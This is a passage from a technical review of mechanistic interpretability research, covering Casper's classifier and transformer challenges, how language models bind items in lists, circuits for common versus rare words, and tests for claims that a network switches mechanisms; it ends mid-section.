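Of the 200 units in the second-to-last layer, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 "detectors" that respond to pictures resembling the reference and 31 "anti-detectors" that respond to pictures resembling its negative, with black and white swapped. The other 121 did nothing useful. The network outputs label 1 if either the detectors or the anti-detectors are active enough.

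An unusual input helped them see this. The reference picture, at distance zero, produced the most extreme activity of one kind. The picture in the dataset that was most extreme in the other direction was an ordinary handwritten 0, which didn't help them. They then made a negative of the reference, which no collection of handwritten digits would contain, and it fitted the other kind of activity perfectly.

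They then tested the two groups by ablation, replacing each unit's activity with its lowest value on the dataset. Without the detectors, the network did no better than chance on pictures closer to the reference and hardly changed on those closer to the negative. Removing the anti-detectors had the opposite effect. This is good evidence for two regimes, and the outputs alone would not have revealed them, since both lead to the same label. (Setting the units to zero would have been misleading. The anti-detectors' normal inactive level is below zero, so zero pushed almost every picture into class 1.)

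The rule that the solvers proposed looks different from Casper's. If p is the brightness of a pixel and c is the brightness of the same pixel in the reference, from 0 for black to 1 for white, their score is the sum of p(c − ½) over all pixels. Casper's distance is the sum of |p − c|. But whenever at least one of the two pixels is pure black or pure white,

|p − c| = c − 2p(c − ½)

The sum of c is the same for every picture, so apart from pixels that are grey in both pictures, the distance is a constant minus twice the score. A medium distance therefore means a medium score, and the two rules are nearly equivalent. Casper accepted the solution.

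Casper's approval confirmed the labelling rule, but a solver could know the rule without understanding the network. Casper regretted publishing the reference picture as a hint, because it let one person find the rule just by trying inputs. He thought the strongest evidence for the mechanism came from a test called causal scrubbing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the activity of each unit with its activity on a different picture, chosen so that the label should stay the same if their explanation was right. When they replaced the activity of all the units at once, 93–94% of the labels stayed the same.

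### A transformer that had not learned the program

The second network is a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's labelling program is deliberately awkward:

1. Start with z = 0, and add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder to z and subtract 5.
4. If x + y < 133 and z < −3, add 5.5.
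5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x is 40, for example, step 3 always subtracts 1. Step 2 subtracts 2 if y is 61 or less, and step 1 adds 3 if y is 65 or more. The label is therefore 0 up to y = 64 and 1 from y = 65 on. At y = 64 the two sides of step 1 tie, since 40² and 200√64 are both 1,600. If the program had used ≤ instead of <, the label at y = 64 would be 1.

Such ties are too rare to reveal much. Only three of the 12,769 possible pairs tie on step 1, while the network gets about 180 pairs wrong. With so few possible inputs, Casper could publish a map of every answer, which showed that the errors lay near the curved boundaries between areas with different labels. But even a complete map didn't reveal the mechanism. Almost any approximate method will go wrong first where the label changes, so the errors aren't evidence that the network switches mechanisms.

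Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes on the map. In their account, it has two filters, each with a stored number for every x and every y. Each filter adds its numbers for x and y and checks whether the total passes a threshold, and the label is 1 only if both totals pass. Attention seemed to do little, since the network gave the same answer as before on 92.9% of pairs when they fixed every head's attention at its average. In a causal scrubbing test of the two filters, the network still labelled about 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% normally.

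They hadn't found the labelling program, but they argued that nobody could recover it from a network that had never learned it. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as a counterexample to the idea that networks generally learn neat programs, because this one seemed to fill in labels from nearby examples.

Casper also criticised the solution for not explaining why the errors clustered at the curves when the network had learned the map's irregular horizontal bars well. One reason may be that the bars come from step 3, which depends only on x, so the network could store one fact per row and learn it from dozens of examples. Where a curve crosses a row depends on both numbers. The training data contained half of the pairs, so it included both pairs beside a given crossing only about a quarter of the time. But the same is true of the straight boundary in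 step 4, so this can't be the full explanation.

Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, proposed a rival account in which the network has a coherent method. For each x, it learns the value of y at which the label should change, such as 64.5 when x is 40, and compares y with that cutoff. It makes mistakes near the boundaries because it hasn't learned to represent the size of y exactly.

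The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Checking whether y is above 64.5 is the same as adding −64.5, a number stored for x, to y and checking whether the total is positive, which has the same form as one of the filters. The main question is whether the network's numbers for y rise steadily, as they would if it had learned to count, or take whatever values fitted the training examples.

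To test his account, Goldstein set the weights of a new transformer by hand. His original method didn't label every pair correctly, and he had to add a rule for rows in which the label changes twice, such as x = 21, where the label is 1 only for y from 5 to 52. The finished network labeled all 12,769 pairs correctly. This proves that the method can do the task, but not that the trained network uses it.

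Comparisons with the trained network gave mixed results. Goldstein fitted a simple linear classifier to predict each network's output from its internal values after the attention layer. It was right 85.2% of the time for the trained network and 75.5% for the handmade one. He raised the second figure to 84.0% by changing how the handmade network combines x and y, but this is weak support for his account because he made the change after seeing the gap. When he added random noise to the handmade network's numbers for y, errors appeared near the boundaries, as in the trained network. However, one area looked wrong, and he called the test "unscientific". By the end, he was slightly less confident in his account.

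His later work on the trained network attributed a larger role to attention. When he fixed the attention of every head except one, the network kept 97.1% of its answers, compared with 92.9% when he fixed them all. The head he left unfixed seems to carry information about y. The network's numbers for y tended to rise or fall, but less smoothly than he had hoped, so they don't clearly favour either account.

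Casper's knowledge of the labelling program can't settle the dispute, because both accounts are compatible with nearly all the labels being correct. Alex could compare the MD5 network with a published algorithm step by step because the builders had copied the algorithm into the weights. Casper's program also has intermediate steps, but training rewarded the transformer only for the final label, so it did not have to calculate z.

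## How language models look up who goes with what in a list

Suppose a language model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then has to answer "What does Tim love?" It needs to keep track of which food goes with which person, which researchers call binding. Even small models do this well, but as with Casper's transformer, more than one mechanism could explain their correct answers.

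Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, consider three:

- The positional mechanism works out that the question is about the fourth pair, and fetches the food in the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism takes the name in the question, and fetches the food that goes with "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism obtains a pointer to the answer itself, the word "tea", and follows it back to that word in the list.

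A model that reads from left to right needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer some questions. When it processes "tea", it has already read "Tim", so it can attach that name to "tea" as a label. It can then answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the word labeled "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, it would need a "tea" label on "Tim", but it hasn't read "tea" yet when it processes "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". At the "tea" in the question, the model retrieves this pointer, and at the last token of the prompt, it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

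On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, because the fourth pair, Tim's pair and the pair containing "tea" are the same pair. This holds for every list in which each name and food occurs once, so we can't distinguish the mechanisms from right answers alone, however many we collect. Repeating a name wouldn't help much, since the question would then have two right answers.

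### Prompts that make the mechanisms disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the mechanisms with activation patching, using pairs of prompts like this:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

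The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt and put it in the same place in the run on the first. They chose a layer where this state already contains information about what to fetch, but where the model hasn't fetched it yet. The possible answers are now all different:

- If the state carries the position "second", the model will answer "jam", the second food in the first list.
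- If it carries the name "Ann", the model will answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie".
- If it carries nothing relevant, the model will still answer "tea".

Both prompts are ordinary, but combining one prompt's list with the other prompt's internal state gives the model an unusual input that no text could produce.

We can tell the mechanisms apart only if the second list makes them lead to different answers. Suppose it began with Ann and pie, followed by Joe and ale. The state would then carry the position "first" and the name "Ann", both of which lead to "ale" in the first list. We couldn't tell from an answer of "ale" which of the two mechanisms the model had used, just as we can't tell from a balance-scale problem whether a child relies on weight or distance unless the two conflict. Keeping the same list and changing only the question would be even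 worse, because all three mechanisms would lead to "ale". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both led to.

The carefully built pairs left one ambiguity. "Pie" is the reflexive mechanism's prediction, but it is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the researchers might simply have copied a finished answer. They therefore replaced the second prompt's answer with a food that wasn't in the first list, such as cod. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, did not answer "cod" when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched the next one. Since the model could output a food missing from the list, the earlier state must have held a pointer.

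### Lists of 3 to 20 groups

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on every list length from 3 to 20 groups and on all ten tasks, which ranged from objects in boxes to Python variables. In most tasks, a group had three items, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. The researchers also tested seven other models from Google, Alibaba and Meta on two of the tasks. The largest had 72 billion parameters.

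All nine models showed the same pattern. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B almost always followed the patched position when that position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the patched position, and they became rarer with distance. The positional signal was still present in the middle of the list, but too imprecise to identify a single group.

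The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper, each raising the score of one group but not the scores of its neighbours. The models relied mainly on the lexical signal to find the last item in a group and on the reflexive signal to find the first, as reading from left to right would require. They used both to find a middle item, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", which names one item that comes before the answer in the list and one that comes after it.

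The positional signal in the middle of the list weakened as the number of groups grew. Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler sentences until all were as long as a 20-group list. This changed the results only slightly, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

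### Why short lists gave a simpler picture

Earlier studies had found good evidence for something like the positional mechanism alone. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models two or three pairs, such as Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches the same tag, called a "binding ID", to both members of a pair. The tag depends on the pair's position in the list, not on its words. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model matched each person with the other country. Swapping the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%.

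Later work described the tags in terms of order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small part of the hidden state mainly encodes order and determines which items the model binds together. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) concluded that models track the position of the correct item. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) described similar markers that indicate whether a character or object is the first or second of its kind.

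In a list of two, every group is at an end, where the positional signal is sharp, so every input is a boundary value. A list of three adds only one that isn't. Short lists also give the mechanisms fewer ways to point to different groups. If each of the three mechanisms picked a group at random, they would pick three different groups 86% of the time in a list of 20, 22% of the time in a list of three, and never in a list of two.

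The simple account worked for the first and last groups in a long list but failed for those in the middle, so testing only the ends would also have missed the problem. Two of the earlier studies used lists of seven, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that position alone reproduced the models' behaviour poorly in those studies. Feng and Steinhardt had also seen hints that the account was too simple. Models had trouble distinguishing tags with similar internal values, and they didn't use the tags at all in one question-answering task.

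### A formula that combines the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score that each group's item receives after patching:

score of group i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is the height at i of a bell curve centred on i_P with width σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weight w_pos is a single number, while w_lex and w_ref can take a different value for each group that their mechanism points to. In a list of n groups, the width is

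σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

With 20 groups, the formula has 44 numbers to fit. The researchers did 150 patched runs for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the model's output probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. The fitted bell curve was wide for groups in the middle and narrow towards the ends.

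They measured agreement with the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task:

| Formula | Question about first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
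| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's reported 95% agreement is therefore a similarity between probabilities, not the share of answers that the formula gets right. Exact position alone, which the researchers call the prevailing view, scores worse on average than giving every group the same probability. Much of that low score is due to false precision, because blurring the position raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76 without adding another mechanism. In Qwen2.5 7B, blurred position alone scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. The evidence for three mechanisms is strong in both models, but Qwen's behaviour depends less on the two other than position.

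### A switch or a blend?

Since position determines the answer at the ends of the list and the other signals matter more in the middle, the model might seem to switch mechanisms along the way. The formula can produce the same pattern without a switch. Suppose that w_pos is 10, that w_lex is 3 and points to a distant group, and that there is no reflexive signal (these numbers are made up):

| Width σ | Score of positional group | Score of lexical group | Odds between the two |
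|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, near an end | 8.0 | 3.0 | 145 to 1 for positional |
| 1.33 | 3.0 | 3.0 | even |
| 3, in the middle | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5 to 1 for lexical |

The weights are the same in every row, but a wider bell curve has a lower peak, so the positional group's score falls below the lexical group's as the curve widens. The more likely answer changes when the two scores tie, even though both signals are present throughout. Someone who recorded only the top answer would see a sudden switch between regimes, although the blend changes gradually.

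The average scores in Gemma 2 2B look like a blend, with a separate peak for each of the three signals. The signals also affected one another in ways not explicit in the formula. When the lexical and positional signals were close together, the lexical peak grew and the positional peak shrank. A nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical peak.

Average scores can't show whether the model blends position and name within a run, because the average would also have two peaks if the model followed the position in half of the runs and the name in the other half. A better test would examine the scores in individual runs, since a true blend should raise both groups' scores in the same run.

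The weights also measure how the model resolves a conflict that ordinary text never creates. Another experiment used ordinary prompts and blocked attention between chosen words instead of patching. When the question was about the first item in a group, the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%, as expected if the word in the list holds the pointer to the answer. When the question was about a later item, they stopped the word in the question from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the lexical mechanism, which needs only the name already in the question. The difference between the two types of question is better evidence for a switch than any change across positions in the list.

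### Later tests

The U-shaped pattern also appeared in a replication that shares one author with the original study. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on lists of ten groups, where it answered over 98% of the questions correctly. They patched between pairs of prompts in both directions, and only 24% of the pairs gave the answers that the positional mechanism predicts. They then searched for a large set of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs gave those answers. The set they found consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last.

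This method finds where the positional account works without anyone choosing the positions in advance. It can't distinguish a switch from a blend, because it sorts prompts into separate sets even if the change between them is gradual. Li and colleagues also trained two classifiers to sort new prompts, one using only the group's number and the other using the model's internal features. Patching succeeded 90% of the time within the set chosen by the first classifier and 98% of the time within the set chosen by the second. So whether the positional account holds depends on more than the group's place in the list.

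A separate group, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), provides less direct support in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They studied prompts that describe the contents of several boxes and then add new objects. Patching positional information worked better for objects added later than for those in the opening description. The group considers this consistent with a stronger positional signal at the ends, although it didn't systematically test position along a list.

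*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the blur. Zhou measured how the hidden state changes when the question moves from one fact in a list to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to the hidden state for a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5 7B answer with the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. In lists of up to eight facts, the internal values for neighbouring positions were closer together later in the list. The closer a position's values were to those of its nearest neighbour, the less reliably the added change made the model answer with the fact at that position.

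Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. But the experiments don't rule out the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The new lists shared no names or foods with the lists that supplied the average, so a lexical or reflexive signal would have had nothing to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that models fall back on blurred position in this situation. Zhou accepts that models also use the lexical and reflexive mechanisms for long lists.

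The mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured in open models from 2024 may not carry over to the newest models. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which a model may have to bind two people to one word. GPT-4o and several other large models struggled with questions about these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding.

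## Circuits that differ by word frequency but compute the same thing

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated mechanisms by moving hidden states between prompts. Another common approach is to extract one circuit for each kind of input and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives good evidence that these circuits can contain different connections even when the model uses the same mechanism. In the paper, a team mostly from the Technical University of Darmstadt extracted circuits for common and rare words. The circuits looked different but did almost the same job, a mismatch the team calls "phantom specialization".

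### A copying task with common and rare words

In the copying task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. It should answer with the target. In a shorter version, "lamp river cold stone … lamp river cold", the right answer is "stone". The meanings of the words don't help, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and copy the word that followed them.

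The researchers used five Pythia models, whose training text is public, and sorted words into four bands, from low to very high frequency, by how often they occur in that text. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. In four conditions, every prompt used words from a single band. The fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to the words' frequency. The four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, got at least 92.9% right in every band. The smallest, with 70 million, got 30% right in the low band and 67% in the very high band, so its results are harder to interpret.

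To find the circuits, the researchers used ACDC, a program that starts with the whole network and tests its connections one by one. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words take the place of the repeated ones. If the model's output probabilities hardly change, the program deletes the connection. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five models, using new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

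### Why the circuits looked specialised

The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. The table shows the average overlaps, along with the accuracy of each circuit on its own condition and on the others:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, others |
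|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words also tended to be bigger. The 1.4B model's circuits averaged 2,567 connections for the low band and 2,024 for the very high band.

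In the 1.4B model, circuits from different frequency bands had an overlap of about 0.37, but two circuits extracted from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the extraction and not from the words. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would lack this comparison and might well report a separate mechanism for rare words, which would be premature.

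### Running each circuit on the other bands

A more direct test is cross-condition transfer, running a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. If the model used different mechanisms for different frequency bands, a circuit should do much worse outside its own band, but accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points (see table).

These are averages, and published circuits can still fail on particular prompts. But in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on a given prompt 78–93% of the time, and pairs from different bands matched slightly more often than pairs from the same band.

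In the 1.4B model, circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones. The low-band circuits scored 79.9% on low-band words, so part of the gap exists because rare words are harder for any pruned network. The rare-word circuits were also larger, which may explain some of the rest. In a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

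The researchers then tested the connections that the circuits shared. Those that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M, which suggests that the circuits have much in common. The smaller set that appeared in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model.

Redundancy could produce this pattern. Suppose either of two connections can do the same job, and ACDC always keeps only one of them. Across five circuits, it might keep the first connection three times and the second twice, so neither would be in all five. Whatever the split, one of them would be in at least three.

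Another result needs more caution. The researchers started with the strict core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added further connections from each band's circuit. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band they came from and 73.3 points on the others. The researchers describe the added connections as ones found in a single condition, but the gain matches the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models, and they found elsewhere that single-condition connections contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably included connections shared by two, three or four conditions, which would make the gain on other bands less surprising.

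### Swapping internal values between bands

In a test that didn't depend on the extracted circuits, the researchers ran a model on a prompt from one band and replaced its hidden state at the last word with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

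This shows that the later layers can use either band's values, but is weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same. The researchers report the layer where swapping worked best, which was near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, for example). By then the hidden state may already contain the finished answer, and two different mechanisms could produce that answer in the same format. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled out a similar problem by using an answer that wasn't in the list.

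In a related result, *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that internal values from one task's circuit could repair the model's work on another task, even when the two circuits shared few neurons. Little overlap between two circuits' neurons therefore doesn't show that they compute different things.

The one clear effect of word frequency was that the model settled on its best guess later for rare words. The researchers read off that guess after each layer and found that it settled 78–90% of the way through the network for low-frequency words, compared with 61–72% for high-frequency words. They don't know why. One mechanism can take longer on some inputs than on others, so the delay alone doesn't show that the model switches to a different mechanism for rare words.

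### Why the level of evaluation matters

In edge-level evaluation, researchers test a circuit by keeping only the connections that the extraction selected and ablating the rest. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If ACDC selected one of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation would keep the other 49 too.

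Those extra connections can make a poor circuit look excellent. In the 1.4B model, the strict core got about 12% right at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model the inflation was 22 points. (These figures are for the strict core, so the inflation for a full circuit, which is already accurate, would be smaller.)

Source-level evaluation also makes transfer tests less informative. If two circuits each contain a few connections from most of the same components, the evaluation turns both into nearly the same large circuit. Both will do well on every band, whether or not the selected connections alone would transfer.

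### What the tests could have missed

The circuits did slightly better on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that this advantage comes from the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced the ablated values with zeros. But zeros left the larger models with almost no correct answers, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When they used average values instead, the advantage in the 1.4B model rose to 4.8 points, though this was not statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

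The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one. It also couldn't detect finer specialisation. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection for every position in the prompt at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions and still have identical circuits. The researchers didn't examine features inside individual components either. The results cover only one family of models and two fairly simple tasks.

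To check whether the same tests would find a single mechanism everywhere, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find a word's earlier occurrence in the prompt and copy what followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and recall a memorised partner for the word. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs (the layers that process each position separately) damaged recall but not copying.

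In these six models, circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between extractions for the same rule, but got only 58% right on the other rule, with two possible answers. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms. But this was an easy case, since the cues require different answers and the mechanisms use different kinds of component. Two similar ways of copying a word would be much harder to tell apart.

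Transfer can also fail in ordinary language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task that differed in surface features or complexity, such as the number of people mentioned. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. If only one of two circuits works on the other's prompts, its mechanism may include the other's. The best evidence for separate mechanisms came from pairs of variants in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. The study found no such pairs in arithmetic.

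### A benchmark that rewards changing methods

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, approached the problem from the other side. They built ROUTEBENCH, a benchmark on which no single method works well throughout, and trained transformers on it from scratch. Each problem gives 32 examples, each consisting of 24 numbers and an outcome, and asks for the outcome of a new case. The best method depends on the hidden structure of the data:

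- Lasso regression works best when only two to four of the 24 numbers matter.
- Huber regression works best when the outcomes contain extreme errors, because it limits their influence.
- Nearest neighbours, which copies the most similar examples, works best when the relationship varies from place to place.
- Ridge regression, which uses all 24 numbers but keeps their weights small, works best in the remaining cases.

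Nobody told the transformers which kind of problem they were solving or which method to use. Zhang and Ma set three criteria for saying that a transformer routes problems to different methods. These are the results for a model with 306 million parameters:

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structural necessity | Change the hidden structure but not the format | Method changed as expected in 85.9% of pairs |
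| Nuisance invariance | Change the format but not the hidden structure | Method stayed the same in 94.8% of pairs |
| Causal editability | Patch in values from a problem that suits another method | Model moved to that method in 73.8% of cases, against 13–25% for control patches |

The model's average error was 0.167, compared with 0.239 for the best single method and 0.150 for a program that always used the right method. The model therefore closed 81% of the gap between the single method and the program, or (0.239 − 0.167)/(0.239 − 0.150). A 612-million-parameter model closed 86.5%.

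However, the "method" here is whichever of the four gave the answer closest to the model's. If ridge gives 2.0, lasso gives 3.0 and the model gives 2.1, the label is ridge. If the model gives 2.5 instead, the two methods tie and the label is meaningless. In the quarter of problems where the two closest methods came nearest to tying, the label matched the best method for the problem only 63% of the time, compared with 94% in the quarter with the clearest difference.

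The model might also blend the methods instead of choosing one. Zhang and Ma proved that a fixed blend can't do the job. Suppose each of two methods is right on half the problems and off by Δ on the other half. If the first method has a share λ in the blend, the average squared error is

½[(1 − λ)² + λ²]Δ²

which is never less than Δ²/4. But this doesn't rule out a blend whose shares change from problem to problem. Zhang and Ma trained one such blend, and it closed 62% of the gap. The 306M model did better, which counts against that particular blend but not against blending in general. When they gradually changed the number of inputs that mattered or the share of outliers, a smaller transformer's answers moved smoothly from one method towards another.

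The patching result also fits a blend better than it first appears to, because the patches probably moved many answers only part of the way towards the other method's answer. The patches moved the model towards a method that was usually wrong for the problem, yet its error rose by only 0.012. Across the six kinds of problem in the benchmark, using the other method in the pair raises the error by an average of 0.13. If the patches had replaced one method with the other in three-quarters of cases, the error should have risen much more.

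Zhang and Ma claim only that transformers trained on ROUTEBENCH can develop internal values that track the suitable method. They do not claim that the model contains a hard switch, or that pretrained language models solve ordinary problems this way.

### When behaviour carries no evidence

ROUTEBENCH uses inputs on which different methods give different answers, but such inputs don't always exist. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks of four on/off units that respond identically to every input in one experiment.

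In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a chain. Its first unit is random at each step, and every later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain.

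Without noise, both outputs would equal the input. (In the recurrent network, the other units' starting values each reach the output by two paths and cancel out.) To include the noise, convert each reliability p into 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. These values multiply as a signal passes through the units:

recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

chain: 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155

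Both outputs therefore match the input (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%, of the time, regardless of the other units' initial states. Repeating this experiment on every input, however many times, would not show which network was being tested.

Recording one internal unit solves the problem. After one step, the second unit of the chain depends only on the first unit, whereas the second unit of the recurrent network depends on three others. If each trial provides D units of evidence on average, measured as the logarithm of the odds, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about

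ln 20 / D = 3.0 / D

trials. Recording the second unit takes about 17 trials, so D is about 0.18. Recording all four units takes about four. For the input–output experiment D is zero, and no number of trials is enough.

The two networks match only at a delay of two steps, so reading the output at another time might distinguish them. But He and colleagues proved that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a chain-like counterpart without loops that matches it at that delay.

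Recording internal units is not always enough either. In another example, two of a network's five units are hidden, and recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the hidden units' 2p − 1 values. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. More data from those three units wouldn't help, but a single intervention that sets one hidden unit can distinguish the two cases.

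The same paper examines ten versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in the random settings used in training. The task is to finish a sentence in which two named people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. All ten versions were 91–99% accurate. The researchers counted how many attention heads they had to patch to change the answer as intended more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two versions, two heads were enough in four versions, and three heads were enough in three versions. In the last version, the smallest set they found had five heads.

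These counts show that different circuits can be equally accurate, but a different count doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism. If the best single head's success rate falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, just below the threshold, the count jumps from one to at least two. In one version, the count changed twelve times during training while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Halving the distance between a success rate and the threshold quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which side it is on. When the researchers tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%.

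### Tests for a claimed switch

A researcher who claims that a network switches mechanisms between two kinds of input should be able to show the following:

1. The circuits for the two kinds of input differ by more than repeated extractions for one kind do. The Darmstadt researchers recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. Each circuit fails on the other kind of input at the edge level. The comparison should allow for differences in circuit size and in how hard the inputs are.
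3. Ablating one set of components damages performance on one kind of input but hardly affects the other, and a second set does the reverse. The detectors and anti-detectors in Casper's image classifier pass this test.
4. Patching internal values changes the method that the network uses, at a layer where the answer isn't yet present. Patches from random inputs and from inputs of the same kind should have much less effect.
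5. The mechanism stays the same when only the wording or format changes.
6. The same procedure finds two mechanisms in a network known to have two and one in a network known to have one. The researcher should also report the smallest difference that the procedure could have detected.
7. Individual inputs near the supposed boundary use one mechanism or the other. If both contribute to the same answer, the network is blending them.

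## Language-model circuits on average and worst-case prompts

Researchers have usually judged language-model circuits by their average performance on prompts made from a few templates. Three circuits found in 2022 and 2023 became standard examples on that evidence, but they have done much worse in later tests.

### Three published circuits

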